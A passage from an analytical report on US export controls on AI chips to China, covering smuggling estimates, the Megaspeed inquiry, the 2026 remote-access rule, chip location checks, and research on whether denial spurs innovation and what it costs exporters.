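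The second method estimates the number of sellers in China and multiplies it by the number of chips each sells a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It adds chips that buyers import without a broker, and reaches a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents. Brokers may exaggerate their stock, or several may offer the same servers. CNAS had a similar problem when it searched three Chinese online marketplaces in 2024. The 132 listings it found implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

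The two results roughly agree, which is mildly reassuring, although both depend partly on the same press reports. Epoch AI gave the lower result more weight, but the combined median is closer to the higher one because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging them pushes the median up.

The table compares this estimate with two others, as Epoch AI reports them. The ChinaTalk newsletter projected its estimate forward from CNAS's figure for 2024, so the two are not independent.

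| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100 equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Up to the end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Indirect evidence also suggests that smuggling was substantial by 2024. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. If the controls had made the chips very scarce in China, they would probably have cost more to rent there.

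### More than 1.5 gigawatts

Nanos and colleagues, at SemiAnalysis, give a higher estimate. They estimate that the restricted chips in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, which is about right for an H100, that would be about a million chips. At 2 kilowatts, which is closer to a B200, it would be 750,000 chips, with the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s.

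Either count is well above Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips. Part of the gap could be real growth, because Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025 and SemiAnalysis was writing in December 2026. But SemiAnalysis derives its figure largely from private data that it sells to subscribers. It compares the chips leaving factories with those installed in known data centres outside China, and finds that too many are missing. An error in either total would change the difference by the same amount.

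Its public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Legal trade can produce this gap, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped. A server made in Taiwan and sent to China through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese in China's statistics and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The mismatch shows that servers reach China indirectly, but the customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone can sell to China.

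Nanos and colleagues answer this objection with prices. Servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and the average rose sharply in 2026. If an AI server costs $450,000 and an ordinary one $15,000, an average of $400,000 means that nearly nine in ten were AI servers. This is a good answer for those shipments, provided customs officers count whole servers as units. Not every sale was necessarily illegal, since some of the servers may have held licensed H200s, but those had to pass through the United States and so should not account for much of the trade through Malaysia.

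Importers who declare smuggled servers to Chinese customs probably do so because the import breaks American law but not Chinese law, so they have little to hide from Chinese officials.

SemiAnalysis estimates the suspicious trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips, roughly a fifth of the million implied by the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on the private data and on chips that reached China in earlier years or by other routes. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is re-export from the United States.

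A separate comparison in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI calls this consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling, though servers assembled in Malaysia and sold legally through a third country would produce a similar gap.

On the whole, several hundred thousand smuggled chips seems likely, and a million by late 2026 is plausible but much less certain.

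### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed inquiry

The largest prosecution concerns Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected to the company, including one of its founders, with conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers. The indictment did not name the company, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). Sources disagree on how much of the equipment arrived. FDD gives $150 million for shipments in April and May 2025, while Epoch AI reads the indictment as alleging that $510 million worth reached China in those months.

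In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that the government had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Singapore has charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million. These cases show that investigators can trace large networks, but usually after the chips have gone. Epoch AI points out that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier shipments. Prosecutors can raise the penalty F in the smuggler's calculation more easily than customs officers can raise the chance of seizure p.

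Megaspeed is harder to judge. It is reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports, and C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found a network of owners who may have ties to China. Epoch AI, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, notes that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, or they may have been in storage, since servers often spend weeks or months in boxes before they are installed.

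The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. Singapore's police found no offence but warned Huang and barred her from returning (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). The Justice Department is still investigating, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

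Smuggling and rented access have both weakened the controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in data centers outside China, which gives them computing power without importing the hardware.

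In 2025 Nvidia maintained that it had no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgement of smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said that Nvidia had complied with the law and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. He also said that when Nvidia tried to check Megaspeed's shipments, it "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

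In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses Huang of having lied repeatedly. The earlier denials are at least hard to defend, since Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list by June 2025 and was still denying evidence of diversion in July. Huang's testimony confirms that smuggling happens but adds little to estimates of its scale, because he gave no figure and said that Nvidia cannot control where its chips go after the first sale.

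### Why renting was legal

In January 2009 BIS advised companies that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an export meant sending hardware, software or controlled technical information abroad, and a customer who only ran a program on somebody else's computer received none of these. In 2009 this was a sensible way to keep ordinary online services out of the licensing system. By the 2020s, however, the guidance let a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 for its own data centre in Singapore rent thousands of them from another company there.

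Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s. The rule still does not treat renting out computing power as an export.

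At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, but under six weeks to complete one of 10^24. The limit therefore rules out training the largest models but leaves room for smaller ones and for modest commercial use. It applies to all of a data centre's Chinese-headquartered customers combined, so a few medium-sized customers could together exceed it.

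According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that work together as a single system count as one, so a provider cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work between connected buildings. A customer could still rent smaller amounts from unrelated providers. Splitting work this way would be awkward for training but much less of a problem for inference, so the rule should slow the training of new models more than the use of existing ones.

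The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS has less leverage over these companies because it can't block chips that have already arrived. The threat will matter most to those that want to keep buying new chips.

Suppliers now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The Commerce Secretary found that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Suppliers don't need a licence to sell to qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent company, as long as they report the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore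 keep expanding in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. The exception has some security rationale, because BIS can punish American companies more easily, but it also gives those companies a commercial advantage.

### Early effects and objections

Companies reacted within about two weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not ship existing orders. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. BIS could not have decided many applications by then, so these reactions mainly show how uncertain companies were. Shipments may recover once BIS starts granting licences.

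Some of the objections concern how the government made the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule also took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the method of combining data centres to be among the main subjects. The firm also calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Companies that relied on BIS's 2009 advice are now being told that they may have broken the law.

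The licence requirement is also hard to apply in practice because it depends on what the supplier knows. BIS expects suppliers and data centres to check carefully who owns their customers, but C4ADS's findings on Megaspeed show how difficult this can be. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Congress is considering further legislation on remote access.

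In a commentary for CNAS, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that the United States should rent chips to China rather than sell them. A provider can cut off a customer who rents chips, but nobody can recall a smuggled chip. Providers also have useful records, since they bill customers for how many chips they use and for how long. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work.

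If the new rule pushes Chinese customers from renting into smuggling, Washington will lose some of that information, and higher demand will raise the price that smugglers can charge. The licences for the five countries should also make diversion riskier, so it is hard to say whether smuggling will rise or fall. But before November 2026 Washington did little to use the advantages of renting, since it neither limited how much Chinese companies rented nor required providers to report it. BIS could use licences to do both. It could also approve large rentals on condition that the provider monitors them, which seems better than refusing every application.

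### What BIS can inspect

BIS has to enforce all this with a small staff. It had fewer than 600 employees in the mid-2020s and carried out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 inspections abroad each year for every kind of controlled product. For years, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia. CNAS puts the bureau's 2025 budget at $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcement. CNAS also estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported deals. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for the bureau's 2026 budget.

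Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, equivalent to 35,000 servers with eight chips each. To seize a fifth of them, the authorities would have had to intercept 7,000 servers in a year. Random inspections could not do that, but a few investigations might, because the two largest alleged schemes account for most of the known diversion and investigators can look for buyers whose orders exceed what their buildings can hold or power.

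Inspections can also fail. Allen's testimony includes evidence that smugglers have deceived inspectors about which servers were in front of them. British customs officers often could not recognise a spinning machine, but even an inspector who recognises an AI server still has to establish whether it is the one on the invoice and whether it will be there next month. CNAS therefore recommends paying whistleblowers, who may know what an inspector cannot see. It also recommends building location reporting into chips.

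### Location checks

A location check would time a chip's reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip in the nearest part of China, almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would need about 20 milliseconds to answer a server there. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, but never nearer. The check can therefore prove that a chip is outside China if a trusted server is close enough, though it cannot give the chip's address.

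CNAS thinks that chip designers could add location checks through software, and that BIS could immediately make them a condition of export licences. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would make location checks compulsory. Adding these checks is a much smaller task than building chips that measure or limit their own computing. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use.

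Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer a location check from outside China while the chip was inside. Extracting a key takes skill and would be hard to repeat across thousands of chips if each has its own. Ansari argues that such hardware needs to reveal tampering, not make it impossible, which is the standard nuclear inspectors apply.

A more common problem would be a chip that does not respond to a check. It may be in China, but it may also be broken, disconnected or still in its box. BIS would need to set a deadline for responses and decide how to treat buyers whose chips miss it. The obvious penalty is to bar further sales to those buyers, which would hurt a cloud company that wants the next generation of chips but not a shell company that has already closed. Checks would also miss the hundreds of thousands of chips that are probably in China already.

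Even so, location checks look worth requiring on new chips. With them, BIS would learn within weeks which shipments had gone missing and who had bought them, whereas the Commerce Department was still investigating Megaspeed two years after it started. The checks would not help with renting, because a rented chip in Malaysia correctly reports that it is in Malaysia, whoever is using it.

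## Whether denial makes the target innovate

Even a control that rarely leaks will eventually fail if the target learns to make what it can no longer buy. Critics of the chip controls believe the controls are pushing China to do this. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said in April 2024 that Chinese technology was still years behind and that the controls were working. Both sides could be right, since a country can innovate more than it otherwise would have and still be behind.

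### Why the effect could go either way

Losing foreign technology makes research harder because engineers have fewer instruments and components to work with and fewer foreign colleagues to learn from. A company that loses sales also has less to spend on research. But losing the technology makes a domestic substitute more valuable, because customers who used to prefer the import now need another supplier.

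Suppose a Chinese company could spend 100 to develop a substitute for an American component, and the Chinese market for that component is worth 1,000 in profit. While the American component is on sale, a successful substitute would win only a tenth of the market. With an even chance of success, the project's expected return is 50, which is less than the cost, so the company does not attempt it. If an export control removes the American component, the substitute could win half the market. Even if the company loses American tools and its chance of success falls to 30 per cent, the expected return is now 150. The project stops being worthwhile only if the chance of success falls below 20 per cent.

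Companies that use the component are worse off than those that might make it. Their products become lower in quality or more expensive, and they gain no new market. They may find a workaround, but they have to pay for it out of shrinking sales.

### The 2007 controls on dual-use goods

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a US rule of June 2007 that restricted exports of certain dual-use goods to China. The draft list had 77 product groups, but BIS dropped 18 after a review. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported goods from any of the 59 controlled groups with firms that had imported goods only from the dropped groups. Both kinds of firm bought sophisticated foreign goods, so they are more alike than importers and ordinary manufacturers would be.

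Relative to the comparison firms, importers of the controlled goods bought 89.5 per cent less of them from the United States. Their total imports of these goods fell by 55.4 per cent, so other countries made up only part of the loss. Their sales fell by 3.4 per cent, but their spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1 per cent, their patent applications by 41.3 per cent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 per cent. The increase in patents continued until the data end in 2013, came mainly from private firms and extended well beyond the controlled technologies.

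These figures are approximate. The study estimates that patents related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 per cent, all other patents by 41.6 per cent and total patents by 41.3 per cent, although a total cannot grow more slowly than both of its parts. The three estimates come from separate regressions on transformed numbers, so they need not add up. When the economists match each importer with a very similar firm, patents still rise, but the increase in R&D is no longer statistically significant.

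BIS also chose the 18 dropped groups deliberately, considering military usefulness first and then American export volumes and foreign availability. In 2006 China had begun a fifteen-year programme to develop its own technology, with chips among the priorities. If the programme favoured the same militarily useful products, some of the extra patents would have appeared without the American rule.

Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded even more strongly in percentage terms. Their patents in related technologies rose by 361 per cent, but this was an increase of only 0.07 applications per firm each year, from about 0.02. Across the 1,321 suppliers in the sample, that is roughly 90 extra applications a year. The sample may also favour successes, because the economists had to identify suppliers from tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the rule, when companies that had succeeded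 in developing a controlled product were more likely to be selling it.

### Firms on the Entity List

Studies of the Entity List are less encouraging for the target. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank study, compares 182 Chinese firms on the list with similar firms outside it. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or by 14.0 per cent after adjusting for quality using citations. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners applied for more patents after listing.

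Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, measure firm size instead of innovation. They find that listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent over the following five years. It had no significant effect on the solvency ratio, which suggests that listed firms shrink but survive. However, all 149 firms in the sample had at least three years of accounts after listing, so the sample leaves out any that collapsed quickly. Smaller firms can still do good research, but they have less money for it.

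The Chinese government replaces some of that money. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) finds that subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23 per cent in the year of listing, while R&D spending did not change significantly. Total assets fell by about 6 per cent, although a second method showed no significant fall. Earlier studies reported that listed firms increased R&D as a share of assets, but Hayakawa and Yang point out that this share rises when assets shrink, even if the firm does no more research.

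They also give figures for Huawei, whose R&D spending grew more slowly after its 2019 listing than before. Spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, or about 12 per cent a year, compared with 19 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. Comparing only the 2018 and 2022 totals can easily make the increase look like a vigorous response to American pressure.

Two other studies find more patenting. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) reports that publicly traded manufacturers increased their patent applications by about 28 per cent after the United States listed them or a related company. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, find increases among the firms the United States listed, their Chinese suppliers and their Chinese competitors. The suppliers' share prices also rose about 3.5 per cent more than expected around the announcements,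 so investors seem to have thought the controls would bring the suppliers business.

### Reconciling the results

| Study | Control | Firms measured | Effect on innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Dual-use goods, 2007 | Importers | R&D up 49.1%, patents up 41.3% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Dual-use goods, 2007 | Suppliers of the controlled goods | Related patents up 361% from a very low level |
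| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, 2013–2019 | Listed firms | Patents down 9.9% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List, 2018–2022 | Publicly traded listed firms | No significant change in R&D |
| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | Entity List, 2018–2023 | Publicly traded manufacturers | Patents up about 28%, but quick approval less common |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Entity List | Listed firms, suppliers and competitors | Patents up in all three groups |

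Some of the disagreement probably arises because the controls cut off different things. The 2007 rule stopped shipments of particular goods but did not single out Chinese firms as unsuitable partners. After an Entity listing, an American partner may prefer to end the relationship altogether. Cao and colleagues find that listed firms then worked with fewer American inventors and more from places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but their patenting still fell. A colleague's tacit knowledge of the field is harder to replace than a missing component, which an engineer can often design around.

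Studies of the same Entity List disagree partly because they define the affected firms differently. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* counts companies related to a listed one as affected, so the listing of the state aerospace group AVIC alone brings in 14 publicly traded firms. The paper also covers later years, when Beijing was pressing companies harder to become self-reliant.

The studies agree most about suppliers. Both studies that follow suppliers directly find that they patented more. Cao and colleagues traced which fields of technology cite which and found something similar. Patenting rose in fields that the listed firms' fields had drawn on, and fell in fields that relied on the listed firms' work. One would expect this if a control hurts the users of a technology and gives its makers new customers, as controls did for Chinese makers of chip tools.

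The length of follow-up also matters, because a substitute can take years to develop. Hayakawa and Yang follow firms for only one year after the year of listing, while the study of the 2007 rule follows them for six. A firm that lost the first year to disruption but produced a good substitute in the fifth would look like a failure in the first study and a success in the second.

Firms already close to the most advanced technology cope better with denial. Cao and colleagues find smaller losses among firms with many earlier patents and in sectors where China was closer to the United States. In the study of the 2007 rule, patenting rose most among firms that had patented before. A target therefore seems to innovate more successfully where it depends less on the denied imports. If this holds for chips, the controls should lead to Chinese substitutes for memory chips and simpler chipmaking tools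 well before an alternative to EUV lithography.

None of these studies measures the effect on China as a whole, because each compares affected Chinese firms with other Chinese firms. If a listed company hires ten engineers from an unlisted one, its patenting may rise while the other's falls, with no net gain for China. The comparison can also miss real gains. If Beijing responds to the controls by subsidising a whole industry, patenting may rise equally in both groups, and the comparison will show no effect.

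### What patents leave out

Patent offices assess whether an invention is new, but they do not test whether it works as well as the American product. Chinese firms have also had reasons to file weak applications, because local governments rewarded them for patents and officials like to see evidence of progress. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* checks for weak applications by measuring the share that the patent office approved within 18 months. The average share was around 9 per cent, and listing reduced it by nearly 4 percentage points. A firm that filed 100 applications and got nine quick approvals before listing would file 128 and get about seven afterwards.

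Quick approval is an imperfect measure of quality, since the patent office gives priority to fields that the government favours. The fall in this measure was steepest at state-owned firms and in fields outside the government's industrial plans. Liu, Ruan and Zheng find that state-owned firms also led the recent increase in patenting among suppliers and competitors, whereas private firms led the increase after 2007. Some of the recent increase may therefore reflect managers showing the government that they are trying. The increase after 2007 looks more solid, because it also appears when the economists count only applications that were later approved.

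Patents leave out much of what matters in chipmaking. A factory raises its yield through thousands of small adjustments, which its owner usually keeps secret. A company can also patent a new light source years before it can run one reliably in a factory. Patents are therefore a better measure of a country's research effort and direction than of how close it is to the frontier.

More research by the target does not necessarily mean that the control has failed. A firm that spends 50% more on R&D to recreate something it used to buy has lost money and engineering time, even if it succeeds, because its engineers could have been inventing something new. Washington could count that as a success if it only wanted to raise China's costs, but not if it wanted to keep China behind.

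### French cotton under the Napoleonic blockade

In 1806 Napoleon tried to close the Continent to British goods, which gave French cotton spinners the kind of protected market that American controls now give Chinese chipmakers. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2015) uses the fact that the blockade worked much better in northern France than in the south. British merchants could still smuggle yarn through Spain and the Mediterranean, so the route to the south changed little, while the route to the north became much longer and more expensive.

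The French Empire had about 380,000 mechanical cotton spindles in 1803 and about 1.4 million in 1812. Most of the growth was in the north, where British yarn had become hardest to get, and some southern mills went bankrupt. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which faced less British competition, did not show this regional pattern. This suggests that protection, rather than some general advantage of the north, caused the growth in cotton spinning.

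The effects also outlasted the blockade. For each extra spindle a region had in 1812 because of protection, it had about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. The published version of the paper (Juhász 2018) finds that these regions also had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

French spinners already had access to spinning machines despite Britain's export ban, and the machines were fairly cheap. Until Napoleon kept out British yarn, the spinners lacked a market where they could sell expensive yarn while they learned. Chinese chipmakers have such a market now, but the United States and its allies also restrict their access to chipmaking machines. The French case is therefore a better guide to older kinds of chip, for which China has most of the tools, than to the most advanced ones.

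### The world's response to China's rare-earth quotas

In 2010 China itself restricted exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, batteries and catalysts. It produced almost all of the world's supply. That July it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent, and a dispute with Japan over a fishing boat soon made matters worse. Prices of individual rare earths rose between 10 and 45 times.

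*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) finds that inventors outside China responded with a surge of patents on using less of the rare earths or replacing them. A hypothetical example shows the incentive. If a motor contains $1 of rare earths, halving the amount saves 50 cents, which is hardly worth an engineer's time. If the price rises twentyfold and no substitute is available, the same improvement saves $10.

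Industries that depended heavily on rare earths did not shrink outside China. In industries with exposure one standard deviation above average, annual export growth rose by 0.35 percentage points after 2010, relative to less exposed industries. Over eight years that adds up to less than 3 per cent, a modest gain, though China had presumably hoped for a loss. In the economists' model, the new technology offsets almost all the harm the quotas would otherwise have done to other countries.

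Finding new supplies was much harder. A mine in California reopened but soon closed again when its owner went bankrupt. China ended the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, but it still processed about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. When China restricted exports again in 2025, manufacturers were still vulnerable. Companies such as Toyota had learned to use less of the metals over those fifteen years, but no one had built a supply chain to replace China's.

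### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Chinese AI developers have a similar choice between making more chips and needing fewer. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, became the best-known example of the second approach when it released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later. It reported training V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, training would have cost about $5.6 million, not counting salaries or earlier experiments. Many commentators concluded that the controls had forced DeepSeek to be efficient.

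Some of DeepSeek's methods do look like responses to the H800. In a 2025 paper about their hardware, its engineers wrote that they trained V3 without tensor parallelism, a common way of dividing each calculation among several chips, because the links between H800s were too slow for it. They might not have looked for an alternative if they had been using H100s.

Most of the savings would have been just as useful on better chips. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Google's researchers had published work on very large models of this kind years earlier. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which Nvidia had designed the H100 to support. Finally, DeepSeek limited how many servers had to work on each token. The controls had not slowed the network between servers, so this would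 have made sense with H100s too.

Companies with plenty of chips were also cutting costs quickly. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, before DeepSeek released V3. The model that reached the lower cost came from Google, which had more computing power than almost anyone. A company that serves millions of users has a strong reason to make each answer cheaper, however many chips it owns. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that V3's training cost was roughly what the existing trend would have predicted. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, but the earlier fall in prices is consistent with his argument.

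DeepSeek's staff described the shortage mainly as an obstacle. Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Nearly two years of controls had therefore not made Chinese developers the more efficient ones, as they should have if scarcity automatically produced efficiency. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, its team wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading American models because it had been trained with less computation.

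DeepSeek was also less short of chips than most Chinese start-ups. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls, so DeepSeek's engineers could run the many experiments needed to find efficient methods. A laboratory with almost no chips would have had an even stronger reason to save computing power but little chance of finding ways to do it.

Broader evidence gives the scarcity argument some support. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers gave relatively more attention to compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them without full retraining. But ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the controls and made these subjects more important everywhere. Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese developers made more use of open-source language-model projects around major American policy announcements. Each Chinese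 project gained about seven extra copies a year, compared with fewer than one for each American project. Developers copy projects to modify the code, so the increase suggests more activity but does not measure its quality.

The controls probably changed which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on and made some of them more urgent. There is little reason to think the controls caused most of the company's progress, and with more chips it could have used the same methods to train a larger model. DeepSeek also published V3's weights and described its methods in detail, so American developers could make the same efficiency gains on far more chips.

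## Costs to the controlling country and the growth of control lists

An export control costs the exporter sales, and the lost customer is often hard to replace. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured what American suppliers lose when BIS restricts one of their Chinese customers. They identified restricted firms from government notices, found the firms' American suppliers in a database of supply relationships, and tracked the suppliers' share prices. To isolate the effect of the news, they compared each share's return with the return that general market movements would predict. Over the twenty days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares returned on average 2.5 percentage points less than predicted.

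The fall in share prices cut the average supplier's market value by $857 million and the suppliers' combined value by $130 billion. Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, but the suppliers' actual revenue, profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell relative to those of similar firms.

American suppliers also gave up Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), the economists' summary of their own study, reports that the suppliers ended relationships with Chinese customers of all kinds 50 to 75 per cent more often, and started 60 to 68 per cent fewer. Some suppliers probably feared that a customer would resell to a restricted firm, and others that BIS would restrict that customer next. In the following three years, the suppliers did not make up the loss with new customers at home or in other countries.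 Non-American companies that already supplied the restricted firms earned more, so some of the lost revenue went to foreign competitors.

The study covers restrictions on named companies, mostly before October 2022, so the $130 billion does not measure the cost of the later chip rules. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a much more drastic measure, an immediate end to all US chip trade with China. It was written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that wants to keep chip controls to a minimum. In the model, American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. Chinese firms would gain only about $9 billion of this, while firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain a total of $62 billion, unless these allies imposed the same controls.

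Controls can raise sales at first. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024) describes a report on the three largest American makers of chip tools, whose revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024, probably because Chinese factories were stockpiling. Some of the cost to the toolmakers will come later, when those customers order fewer tools.

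### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia's annual reports give its sales to customers billed in China, including Hong Kong.

| Year ending in January | Sales to China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

Nvidia's sales to China more than doubled in three years despite the controls that began in October 2022, because the company kept designing chips that the rules allowed. But its sales elsewhere grew much faster. If China had kept its earlier 26 per cent share of Nvidia's revenue, the company would have sold about $34 billion there in the last of these years, $17 billion more than it did.

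The controls cost Nvidia less than the value of its lost sales in China, because it could not make enough chips for everyone who wanted them. A chip that it could not sell in China usually went to another buyer. British machine makers with full order books had been in a similar position. But Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, and few other customers wanted it. When the US government barred the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

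### Whether lost sales reduce innovation

Chip companies pay for research largely out of revenue, so lost sales could eventually weaken the lead that the controls are meant to protect. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examines research spending, patents and executives' remarks to investors at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries since 2017. It finds no substantial evidence that the controls have harmed innovation.

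The CSIS findings are compatible with the New York Fed results. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in suppliers' capital spending, so companies seem to have cut jobs before long-term investment. The two studies also cover different firms. Some of the allied companies in the CSIS study may have gained customers from American ones, and a group average could hide damage to smaller suppliers.

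The CSIS result is less reassuring because the study covers the AI boom, an unusually good period for the industry. Demand for AI chips grew so quickly after the October 2022 controls that companies could lose Chinese customers and still increase their research budgets. In a slump, the same loss might force them to cut research.

### What happened to American satellites

In 1995 and 1996, Chinese rockets carrying American-made satellites failed, and engineers from the manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate. Members of Congress feared that the engineers' advice would also help China build better missiles. Congress therefore moved commercial communications satellites onto the State Department's munitions list, which covers weapons, with effect from March 1999.

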